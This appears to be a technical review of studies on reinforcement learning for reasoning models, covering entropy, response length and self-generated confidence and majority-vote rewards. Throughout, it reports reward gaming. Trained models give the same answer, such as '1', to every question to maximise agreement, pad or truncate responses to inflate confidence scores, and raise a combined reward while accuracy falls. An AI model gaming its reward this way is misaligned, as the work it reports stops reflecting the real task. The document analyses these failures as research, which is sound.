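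The argument is correct about the maximum, but any policy that always gives the same answer to a given prompt also earns it, even if its answers differ from prompt to prompt. With 1,000 prompts and ten candidate answers for each, there are $10^{1000}$ ways to choose one answer per prompt. All of them earn an average reward of 1, including the ten that give one answer throughout and the one that is correct on every prompt. The argument therefore shows that a universal answer is a possible outcome, but not that it is likely. The theorem for separate prompts in fact suggests that answers will differ from prompt to prompt.

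A KL penalty only slightly favors the majority answer over a universal answer when their rewards are tied. Moving all the probability to an answer that the reference model gave with probability $q$ produces a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$ nats. This is 0.92 for a majority answer with probability 0.40 and 6.9 for a universal answer that the reference model gave once in a thousand samples. With the penalty coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat's team used, and with the divergence counted over the whole response, the two penalties differ by 0.006, compared with a maximum reward of 1.

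The argument for a universal answer therefore has to rest on the path training takes, where how easily the model can reach such an answer matters more than the optimum. One change to the parameters, such as one that makes the model tend to end with 0, can raise agreement on thousands of prompts at once, whereas separate answers have to be settled prompt by prompt. But an answer that almost never appears among the samples wins no votes and earns no reward. A universal answer must first lead the vote on some prompts and then spread to others through the shared parameters, most easily to prompts where the vote is still close.

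Training sometimes leads a model to give the same final answer to different questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) prints two samples from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One question asks for the mass of sucrose in a solution and the other for the top speed of a wheel. In both samples, the reasoning reaches the correct result, but the model gives 0 as its final answer and receives a reward of 1.0.

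## Entropy, length and accuracy when the reward is verified

Entropy also falls when an outside check supplies the reward, often steeply and early. In most such runs accuracy rises or levels off, so falling entropy alone doesn't show that training is failing.

### How far entropy falls

In *iGRPO*, Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 7,500 competition problems of the MATH dataset, with a verified reward and no KL penalty or entropy term. Policy entropy fell from 2.45 nats to 0.60 after 10% of training and 0.42 by 30%, then stayed flat for the rest of training. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 67.8% to 68.3%. The paper prints a starting average of 61.93%, which doesn't match its own six scores.

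That curve describes a run and doesn't test the effect of entropy. With the same paper's new method, which puts the model's best draft into the prompt before it answers again, entropy fell more slowly (0.80 at 15% of training) and the model scored 69.9%. Hatamizadeh's team attributes the score to the longer exploration. But the method also changes what the model reads, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped.

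Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much wider survey in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. According to a blog summary of the paper (2025), they trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain.

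Absolute entropy levels differ so much between models that no single number marks a collapse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, starts at about 0.37 nats, below where the DeepSeek model ended. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book of training logs, describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Verma's explanation is that the agent's samples became so alike that they earned equal rewards, which left GRPO nothing to learn from. This is plausible, but it rests on the log of one run.

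### Does lower entropy buy accuracy?

Cui's team fitted the validation score $R$ of their runs to the policy entropy $H$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

With $a$ positive, the score rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b-a$ at $H=0$. For a run that starts at 2.45 nats, the formula predicts 95% of the attainable gain by the time entropy falls to 0.42. According to the blog summary, constants fitted on the first 36 steps predicted the scores of the next 200 to within about one percentage point, and the constants depended on the model's size but not on the algorithm. Cui and colleagues conclude that training trades entropy for performance and stalls when the entropy runs out. Zhang and colleagues cite the relation in their study of confidence rewards, where readers could easily take it to mean that lowering entropy improves a model.

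The smooth curve doesn't show that either quantity causes the other, because two quantities that both change fast at first and then flatten will fit one regardless. Predicting the next 200 steps only tests whether the curve continues. The paper limits the finding to runs "without entropy intervention", and runs with the team's own interventions did not follow the curve. The team's page in the documentation for the training library verl, *Recipe* (2025), reports that a penalty on selected tokens kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO's plateau. Average scores were 2.0 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points higher for a 32-billion one. If the same constants had applied, higher entropy would have meant lower scores.

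In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that level during training. Accuracy still rose, and on the AIME 2024 competition problems it ended higher than in the run without the bonus. The table gives some of their runs. Average accuracy is the mean over 64 samples per question, and the last column counts a question as solved if any of the 64 is correct. Both are averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

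| Run | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Higher upper clipping bound | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Only tokens with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
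| Only tokens with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

Final entropy differs by a factor of 60 among the trained models, while average accuracy differs by about three points. The harm from very low entropy shows more clearly in the last column, where the two runs that ended below 0.02 nats had the fewest questions solved at least once. The accuracies come from the checkpoint that scored best on AIME 2025, but the entropies come from the end of training, so a late decline in accuracy would not show.

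In the same paper, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy varies with the task and the model. Within the Qwen runs, it was −0.89 on programming problems and 0.09 on the MATH500 benchmark. On a test of instruction following, it was 0.63 for Qwen and −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the sign can differ between models, entropy is not much use as a gauge of accuracy.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) later disputed the entropy reading. Yu, Li and Wu trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six verified-reward objectives, one seed each, and found that the runs' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training and still scored 61.0% on MATH500 with the smaller model and 71.0% with the larger. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), a higher clipping bound prevented entropy collapse,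 but performance still stalled later.

Yu's team also explain why the average misleads. If $p$ is the share of correct samples, policy entropy (averaged within each response first) splits into

$$H=p\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Yu and colleagues found that wrong samples had higher entropy than correct ones at all twelve endpoints they report. On questions with enough samples of both kinds, the difference was statistically clear at ten of the twelve. If correct samples average 0.2 nats and wrong ones 0.5, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% lowers average entropy from 0.38 to 0.29, even if neither kind of sample becomes more certain. Part of the fall under a verified reward may therefore come from getting more answers right. But every trained model they could assess also used a narrower range of valid solution strategies than before, so some of the loss of diversity is real.

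### Which tokens drive the fall

Jin, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. When a sampled token has advantage $A>0$, the update raises its logit in proportion to $(1-\pi)A$ and lowers the logit of every other token $v$ in proportion to $\pi(v)A$. A negative advantage does the reverse. The researchers argue that because likely tokens are sampled most often, positive advantages concentrate probability on them and negative advantages spread it to other tokens.

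Sampling likely tokens more often isn't quite enough to push the model steadily towards certainty, though. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and both have an advantage of 1. Drawing the likely token raises its logit by 0.2, and drawing the other lowers the likely token's logit by 0.8, so the average change is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$. For a steady push, the likely tokens must also have larger advantages, as in the covariance lemma, or the model must make several updates on the same samples. The comparison used four updates per batch, which may account for part of the effect.

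The experiment supports a causal claim about entropy because it intervenes on which tokens are used for training. Entropy was lowest when training used only tokens with non-negative advantages and highest when it used only tokens with non-positive advantages. The pattern was the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with entropies of 0.03 and 2.18 nats respectively. The high-entropy Llama run averaged 17.1% on mathematics, compared with 21.4% for ordinary GRPO with the same number of updates.

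Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, attribute the fall in entropy to a narrower group of tokens, those the model has already mastered. They count a token as mastered if it is in a correct sample and the model gives it a probability of at least 0.99. In three Qwen3 models, entropy fell during ordinary training but rose when the team left the mastered tokens out of the update. This too is a causal test, but how training on these tokens lowers entropy is less obvious than the paper suggests. If one token has probability 0.99 and a single other token has the rest, the entropy at that position is only 0.056 nats, so making such positions fully certain can't lower the average by more than that. For a larger fall, training on these tokens would have to make the model more certain at other positions, through the shared parameters.

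Entropy can also change when the reward carries no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on random rewards and a 3-billion-parameter model on true rewards, with three seeds each. Changing the clipping bounds, which limit the size of an update, altered entropy in both models, so clipping itself affects entropy whatever the reward.

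Evidence for the covariance lemma in real runs is mixed. Cui's team reported an exact match between covariance and entropy change. Jin, Gao and colleagues found only weak correlations, and suspect this is because the AdamW optimiser rescales updates in a way the derivation ignores. Yu's team found that a covariance computed over the whole vocabulary predicted the direction of entropy change between neighbouring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, excluding failed runs.

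### Confidence without discrimination

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than incorrect ones. Jin, Gao and colleagues found that after GRPO on verified rewards, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller. The model was more confident overall, and its confidence was a weaker indicator of whether an answer was right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed in the same way.

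They then varied the coefficient of an entropy term from −0.001, which rewards certainty, to 0.002, which rewards uncertainty. Settings that lowered entropy more produced worse overconfidence. The paper calls this a potential correlation, which is slightly too cautious because the team set the coefficient themselves. But an entropy term changes the whole course of training, so the experiment doesn't show that low entropy itself was the cause.

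Confidence rewards depend on this gap. If training on true answers narrows it, there is no obvious reason to expect training on confidence rewards to preserve it better.

### Length can drift too

A reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer gives no incentive for brevity until a response hits the token limit. The original GRPO objective even pushes each token down less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, because it divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. An advantage of −0.58 pushes each token down by 0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and by 0.00058 in one of 1,000.

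Yu and colleagues report the most dramatic failure, which occurred with Clip-Cov, an objective that excludes from the update the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Responses had grown to the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Clip-Cov had the best average of the six objectives with the 3-billion-parameter model, and the experiment used only one seed, so the failure could be due to chance as much as to the method.

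A correct check couldn't rescue this run because, at a success rate of 0.2%, about 98% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer (if all problems are equally hard) and so produce no update. More generally, Aphale and Liu show in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that for success probability $p$ and group size $g$, the expected variance of the rewards is $p(1-p)(g-1)/g$, which vanishes as $p$ goes to 0. They gave a 3-billion-parameter coding model between 1.0 and 5.8 passes of supervised training on example solutions before starting GRPO. Over three seeds, the peak share of problems solved within ten attempts fell from 0.806 to 0.481 as the supervised training got longer. They attribute this to entropy collapse before reinforcement learning began, though longer supervised training changes more than entropy.

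Jin, Gao and colleagues dropped the base version of Llama-3.1-8B because it often repeated itself endlessly during training. Verma's search agent had the opposite problem in a late phase labelled "lazy collapse", when it did worse on questions that need several linked searches.

Longer responses aren't always a problem. In the run with tenfold higher entropy that verl describes, responses lengthened steadily while test scores stayed above the baseline. verl reports that the two rose together but gives no correlation coefficient. Jin, Gao and colleagues measured a high correlation between entropy and the variety of wording across responses, 0.88 for Qwen and 0.89 for Llama.

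Length can also distort the entropy measurement. Hatamizadeh and colleagues average over all tokens in a batch, so long responses count for more. Suppose a batch has seven 500-token responses with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token and one repetitive 4,000-token response with an average of 0.02. The average over all tokens is 0.15, but averaging within each response first and then across responses gives 0.27. A single long, repetitive response can therefore look like a loss of entropy across the whole policy.

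### What the outside check changes

With a verified reward for correct answers, the average reward on the training prompts is the accuracy on those prompts. Accuracy on new questions can still fall as this reward rises. When Jin, Gao and colleagues raised the number of updates per batch for Llama from one to four, the reward on training problems went up, but average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks fell from 26.0% to 21.4%. The model had overfit, though it was still more accurate than before training, when it scored 14.6%.

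The protection also lasts only as long as the reward measures the task. Verma's search agent at one point received a combined reward that included credit for its search behaviour, and that reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. All the components came from outside the model, but some rewarded activity that did not lead to correct answers.

Verified and agreement rewards lower entropy in the same way when the model's most frequent answer is correct. If that answer is wrong, only the verified reward discourages it, and only when at least one sample is correct.

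## Training runs that reward confidence

In most published runs that reward confidence, accuracy starts to fall within tens or a few hundred updates, and responses become much shorter or highly repetitive.

### What the early gains consist of

Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on the 7,500 problems of MATH. They trained each model with their method, Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, and separately with ordinary GRPO, which rewards answers that match known ones. Both methods used the same settings, including 128 problems per update, 7 samples per problem and a KL penalty of 0.005. The scores below are percentages on GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH500 (harder competition problems), LiveCodeBench (writing programs) and CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output).

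| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | before training | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B | known answers | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 |
| 1.5B | self-certainty | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 |
| 3B | before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| 3B | known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| 3B | self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

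In mathematics, models trained with self-certainty as the reward scored within two to four points of models trained with known answers. The larger model also improved more at programming with self-certainty than with known answers, although it had trained only on mathematics. Zhao's team think this is because self-certainty covers the whole response and not just its ending. The smaller model's results fit that explanation less well, since it did worse on CRUXEval-O with self-certainty than with known answers.

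The untrained 1.5B model wrote repetitive gibberish, and both rewards reduced it. Much of the gain from 0.2% to 71.1% on school arithmetic therefore comes from learning to write an answer at all, and most of it can't come from better arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by training Qwen2.5-3B on the same problems and sorting its MATH500 answers by correctness and format. Before training, the model got 291 answers right, but 31 of those were in the wrong format and received no credit. After 20 updates, it got 289 right, and only one of those was in the wrong format. Measured accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.3%, although the model got two fewer answers right.

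After 40 updates, the model gave 261 correct answers. Zhang's team reports 235 and cites it as evidence that reasoning had degraded, but the paper's breakdown shows that the two totals were swapped and 235 is the number of wrong answers. The model did get worse, but by about 30 correct answers instead of 56.

A limit on response length can produce a similar gain. Zhang's team show two responses in which Qwen3-1.7B finds the correct answer after about 2,800 tokens, keeps checking it, and hits the 3,072-token limit before finishing. After 40 updates with token-level entropy as the reward, the model solves both problems because it stops sooner.

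He and colleagues tested more directly whether a confidence reward corrects mistakes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH500 problems, one problem at a time for 100 updates, with the average log-probability as the reward. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, as the theory of separate prompts predicts.

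Training on one problem can also change a model's answers to others. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems where its most confident sample was mostly wrong, and its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. But those two had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. Sharpening can therefore spread between problems, but this result is little evidence of how often the spread helps.

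### Rise and fall on mathematics

Zhang's team also measured how long the gains lasted. Their set-up was close to Zhao's, with the same training problems, 128 per update, and the same KL penalty, but with 8 samples instead of 7. They tested the model on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2025 every 20 updates, up to 80. The table gives MATH500 accuracy in per cent for two of their three rewards.

| Model | Reward | Start | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
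|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | token-level entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | token-level entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | token-level entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
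| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | token-level entropy | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |

Zhang's team put the turning point at about 20 updates. That fits the self-certainty results for the first three models, though Qwen3-4B was already below its starting score on MATH500 by then. It fits the entropy-based rewards less well. When trained on token-level entropy or average log-probability, the two Qwen3 models reached their best score after update 20 in nine of the twelve combinations of model, reward and test.

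Qwen2.5-3B broke down completely with both entropy-based rewards, before update 20 with average log-probability and before update 40 with token-level entropy. The team describes these breakdowns as very large gradients followed by a sudden drop in response length. With self-certainty, the model declined steadily but did not break down.

After 80 updates with token-level entropy, Qwen3-4B still scored almost 20 points above its starting level on MATH500. On AIME 2025, the same training raised its score from 50.0% to 61.5% by update 20, but the score then fell to 30.8%. The length limits may explain the difference, since the team allowed 3,072 tokens per response on MATH500 and 20,480 on AIME. A model that learns to write less does better on moderate problems under a tight limit, but worse on hard problems that need long reasoning. The AIME scores are also rough, because they are all multiples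 of 1/26 and a single problem is worth almost four points.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is the exception. With self-certainty as the reward, it improved at every checkpoint on both GSM8K and MATH500, and its GSM8K score rose from 26.5% to 77.9%. Zhang's team attribute this to the mathematical knowledge the model had acquired earlier, which lets it reason well even as it becomes more certain. That is plausible, but the run lasted only 80 updates, and with token-level entropy as the reward, the model's MATH500 score had already fallen at the last checkpoint.

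Zhang's and Zhao's results on Qwen2.5-3B are hard to reconcile. Their starting scores are within two or three points of each other on both mathematics tests, and Zhang's gains by update 20 are close to those Zhao's team report. But Zhao's team say MATH500 accuracy levelled off, whereas in Zhang's run it had fallen below its starting point by update 60, around the end of the first pass through the data. The two teams used different training software. Their sample counts per problem also differed by one, but that seems too small to matter. Each result comes from one run, so chance could explain some of the gap.

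### Why responses shrink or swell

He's team compared five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Four were based on confidence (self-certainty, token-level entropy, average log-probability and raw probability), and the fifth was majority voting. The team trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems, tuned the settings separately for each reward, and tested on three competition benchmarks with 32 responses per problem. The default run used 8 samples per problem, 64 problems per update and no KL penalty, and made one pass through the data, about 270 updates.

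The rewards failed in three ways. With self-certainty or majority voting, the model got worse slowly and did not collapse within the pass. With the raw probability as the reward, its responses became very short. With either entropy-based reward, it padded its responses with repeated text.

The last two failures differ because one reward multiplies token probabilities and the other averages over tokens. Every added token lowers the raw probability of a response, so the easiest way for the model to raise that reward is to stop sooner. An average over tokens rises when the model adds text that is more predictable to it than the rest of the response.

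He's team suggest that dividing by length, for example by using the average log-probability, would reduce the raw probability's bias towards short answers. It probably would, but the average log-probability was one of the two rewards that led to repetition in their comparison.

Rewarding average log-probability can also encourage shorter responses. The average depends only on the share of predictable tokens, which a model can raise by adding predictable text or deleting unpredictable text. Suppose a response has 7,000 tokens of exploratory reasoning at an average log-probability of −1.1, followed by 300 tokens of code at −0.2. The average for the whole response is −1.06. If the model cuts the reasoning to 700 tokens and keeps the code, the average rises to −0.83. The deleted reasoning may have been what made the code correct, but the reward does not measure correctness.

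Whether a run makes responses longer or shorter may therefore depend on how long they are at the start. A model that already writes close to the length limit has almost no room to add padding, but it can remove thousands of tokens of uncertain reasoning.

### The code runs

The model in Jin and colleagues' main experiments started in that position. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, and at step 10 its responses averaged about 7,300 tokens, against a limit of 8,192. The team trained it on 6,753 competitive programming problems, with 16 samples per problem and no KL penalty. Each step used 64 problems, so one pass through the data took about 105 steps. They compared four rewards based on the model's confidence (self-certainty, token-level entropy, average log-probability and the top-two gap) with GRPO rewarded by real test cases.

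By step 100, all four confidence rewards had cut the average response to between 731 and 1,049 tokens. Trajectory entropy, the negative average log-probability, had fallen from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21. With verified rewards, responses still averaged about 5,300 tokens and trajectory entropy was 0.92. Although the confidence rewards made responses shorter, the share of repeated text rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, compared with 0.002 under verified rewards.

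The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 (279 programming problems, four attempts each) and response length at the end of each run.

| Reward | Best accuracy (step) | Last accuracy (step) | Last length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (50) | 9.3% (200) | about 600 |
| Token-level entropy | 16.6% (30) | 13.9% (160) | about 8,100 |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% (50) | 13.9% (170) | about 8,000 |
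| Top-two gap | 15.0% (40) | 13.3% (150) | about 8,180 |
| Test cases (GRPO) | – | 15.4% (100) | about 5,300 |

The early peaks are weak evidence of learning. Token-level entropy's 16.6% is the best of many checkpoints, and it is 1.2 points above the verified run's 15.4%, a difference of three or four problems out of 279. Comparison with a random reward is more informative. Jin's team tried one with the same model and a limit of 16,384 tokens, and it scored 15.2% on the same test, while the best confidence reward scored 14.5% and the verified reward 18.5%. The random reward also beat all four confidence rewards on AIME 2024. In this model, rewarding confidence seems to have had little benefit beyond that of a random reward.

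The later losses are clearer. The model trained with self-certainty as the reward lost almost six points, or about 16 problems. Performance also fell in mathematics, on which the model had not been trained in these runs. With the top-two gap as the reward, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105, a loss of five problems out of 30.

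When Jin's team doubled the response limit for testing, the verified model's accuracy on AIME 2024 at step 80 rose from 25.2% to 28.6%. The models trained on confidence no longer benefited at later checkpoints, because their responses had become too short to use the extra length.

### Short first, then long

All four confidence rewards had shortened responses to about 1,000 tokens by step 100 in the main comparison. The final lengths in the table come from the paper's appendix, which uses the same settings but runs to steps 150–200. Three of the four runs there end with responses at the length limit.

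These are very probably the same runs continued for longer, though Jin's team don't say so. The settings match, and so do the peaks, which are 16.6% at about step 30 for token-level entropy and 15.1% at about step 50 for the average log-probability. If they are the same runs, the responses shrank to about a seventh of their starting length and then grew roughly eightfold within 50 to 70 more steps. The appendix gives only the starting and final lengths, so the responses appear to have grown slightly throughout.

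This reading also weakens one of the team's explanations. Runs with 8 or 12 samples per problem ended with short responses, which the team took to mean that the number of samples changes the direction of the collapse. But if responses lengthen only after step 100, a run that stops earlier would end before they do. At least the self-certainty runs stopped that early, at step 80 with 8 samples and step 70 with 12.

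The averaging rewards can explain the two stages. At the start there was little room for padding, so the model could gain most by cutting uncertain reasoning. Once responses had shrunk to 1,000 tokens, the model had about 7,000 tokens free, and filling them with near-certain text would raise the average again.

Padding alone can't explain the drop in entropy. A 1,000-token response with a trajectory entropy of 0.15 has 150 nats in total. If padding extended it to 8,180 tokens and the added tokens contributed no entropy, its trajectory entropy would be 0.018. For the top-two gap, measured entropy ended at 0.005, less than a third of that. The useful part of the response must also have become more certain.

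The self-certainty run kept its responses short to the end, at about 600 tokens, and was less accurate than the three padded runs. The padded responses averaged close to the length limit, but those models still solved more than 13% of the problems, so they presumably wrote the program before the repetition.

The self-certainty run may never have started padding because that reward has no upper bound, so the model can keep raising it in a short response. The other three rewards are bounded, and a model near the bound can gain little except by padding, which dilutes the few uncertain tokens that remain. Jin's runs don't test this explanation.

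### Is self-certainty the safest reward or the worst?

He et al. found that self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to degrade, and they suggest that comparing each position with a uniform distribution sharpens the model less aggressively than maximising probability directly. In Jin's code runs, self-certainty ended with the lowest accuracy. Both studies use the same formula, so the formula alone can't explain the difference.

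The obvious candidate is the task, mathematics in one study and programming in the other. Zhang's results count against it, since they are also from mathematics, and there self-certainty did worse than token-level entropy on both Qwen3 models. In Zhao's work, self-certainty also helped with code. A 3-billion-parameter model that they trained on programming problems went from 9.3% to 15.3% on LiveCodeBench. But they stopped after 50 steps, about where accuracy peaked in Jin's run, so the result says nothing about what would have followed. (Their learning rate was also ten times Jin's, so the steps are not directly comparable.)

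The number of samples per problem is a less likely explanation. Jin's team used 16 and He's default was 8, and Jin's self-certainty runs declined more gently with fewer samples. But in He's sweeps, self-certainty stayed steady at every sample count.

The difference in starting models fits the evidence better. He et al. began with a base model, and Jin et al. with one trained to write very long reasoning. Zhang's results show a similar split. Self-certainty outlasted both entropy-based rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, but did worse than token-level entropy on the two Qwen3 models, whose sample responses include long stretches of self-checking. In Zhao's runs, self-certainty made Qwen2.5-3B write longer responses than rewards based on known answers did, the opposite of its effect on Jin's model. A reward that favours certainty can do more harm to a model whose reasoning contains a lot of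 uncertainty.

Jin's team also have a result that doesn't fit. When they trained Qwen3-4B on the same programming problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the model scored 41.5% on LiveCodeBench v5 with the self-certainty reward and 34.6% with verified rewards. Self-certainty took the lead early and was still ahead at step 105. On the newer v6 problems, the scores were nearly equal, at 26.3% with self-certainty and 26.5% with verified rewards. On AIME 2024, verified rewards were slightly ahead, at 64.7% to 62.9%. In Zhang's mathematics runs, self-certainty lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 from the first checkpoint. Those runs used different training problems, a KL penalty and a much tighter token limit at test time, any of which could have contributed to the different result.

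Self-certainty may also look safer in He's comparison because the team tuned the settings for each reward, while Jin's team used one set of defaults for all of them. He's team also report that self-certainty gained little in their runs, which may have left less improvement to lose later. Neither study reports repeating these comparisons with different random seeds, so some of the disagreement could be noise. The cleanest test would be to train both starting models on both tasks with the same settings.

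### What small models leave open

The models in these comparisons have at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones did not consistently do better or worse. Confidence rewards failed on Jin's 1.5-billion-parameter model, but one of them, self-certainty, did well on the 4-billion-parameter one. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is specialised in programming, all four confidence rewards again shortened the responses and increased repetition. With the best of them, the model scored 17.1% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 22.1% with verified rewards.

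A model's starting ability may matter more than its size. At 15% accuracy, about six samples in seven are wrong, so a reward that favours confident samples will usually favour wrong ones unless confidence is a very good guide to correctness. At 35–40%, Qwen3-4B produces far more correct samples. If starting ability does matter more, a stronger model might gain more from a confidence reward before its accuracy falls. But it would also gain less from learning to finish its answers and format them correctly, which accounted for much of the early improvement in these small models. Zhang's team saw this with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, which started at 63.6% on MATH500 and lost accuracy from the first checkpoint with all three rewards.

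## Training runs that reward agreement between samples

An agreement reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can't raise it directly by padding its responses or cutting uncertain reasoning. In several published runs, training on voted answers did about as well as training on known answers for hundreds of updates. In the clearest failure, the model learned to give the same answer to every question.

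### Training on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues gave the first main demonstration, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in April 2025. They removed the answers from a benchmark, trained a model on the questions with majority-vote rewards, and scored it on the same questions. This is legitimate because the training doesn't use the benchmark's answers, but improving on a fixed set of questions is easier than improving on new ones.

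The team report that TTRL performed nearly as well as training on the same questions with their true answers, and that it can beat what they call its upper limit, the accuracy of a majority vote. Sharpening the answers to each question separately could only match that vote. For TTRL to beat it, some of the most common answers must have changed from wrong to right during training, either by chance where the leading answers were close or because training on one question helped with another.

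### Level with known answers, until DAPO

Shafayat and colleagues used the same reward in ordinary training, with separate questions for testing, and called the method Self-Rewarded Training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 samples per prompt and paired each run with one that used known answers. They tested both on three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC) and averaged the results over 32 samples per question.

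The result depended on the training problems. On MATH-12K, a set of about 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, voting gave about the same gain as known answers. On AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, it did as well or better over ten passes through the data. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked at about 400–600 steps and then collapsed on all three tests, while the run with known answers kept improving. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test, so the damage was probably not specific to one kind of problem. In a repeat with the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, training was again stable on MATH-12K and collapsed on DAPO, with mixed results on the old AIME problems.

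Training on votes can improve a model only where the vote is more accurate than a single sample. Shafayat's team call this difference a generation–verification gap, and they measured one on three of their test sets. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, the vote is almost always right, and training can raise accuracy on that question from 40% towards 100%. Once all the samples agree, the gap has closed and the model can learn nothing more from that question. Further progress requires the votes to become more accurate during training.

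In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Shafayat's team add synthetic reasoning tasks and report that training improves the model's feedback as well as its answers, which drives further gains until the collapse. The first version, from May 2025, offers more modest support for this claim. After test-time training, a vote among 32 samples from the trained model beat the same vote by the original model. The team describe the margin as limited, though it was larger on larger test sets.

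### What the collapsed model writes

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 1 to every problem. One prompt asks how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the correct answer is 8). Before training, the model began by looking for the largest integer whose square is below 2023. After training, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Another response consisted of a hyphen, a row of slashes and the answer 1.

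At the collapse, accuracy dropped while the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. Sharpening alone would not produce a large jump in divergence. If a model always gives an answer it used to give 7% of the time, and otherwise writes as before, it diverges by only 2.7 nats over the whole response. Answering a question about squares with "espionage" is a much larger departure from the starting model.

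The KL penalty was too weak to stop this. With the team's coefficient of 0.001, even a divergence of 250 nats lowers the reward by only 0.25, if the penalty is summed over the whole response. Raising agreement from 40% to 100% adds 0.6.

Giving the same answer to every prompt earns the maximum reward, which explains the final answer of 1 but not the gibberish before it. One possible explanation for the gibberish is that an update reinforces every token in the samples that gave the winning answer. Once the answer no longer depends on the reasoning, any text before it gets the same reinforcement, and coherent text earns no extra reward. Short responses also have an advantage because they never reach the limit of 3,072 tokens. Some of the original model's responses did, and a response that is cut off before its answer can't win a vote. Shafayat's experiments don't test either idea.

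The science samples described earlier, in which a 3-billion-parameter model reasoned correctly and then answered 0, may show the same failure at an earlier stage.

### Policy entropy can move either way

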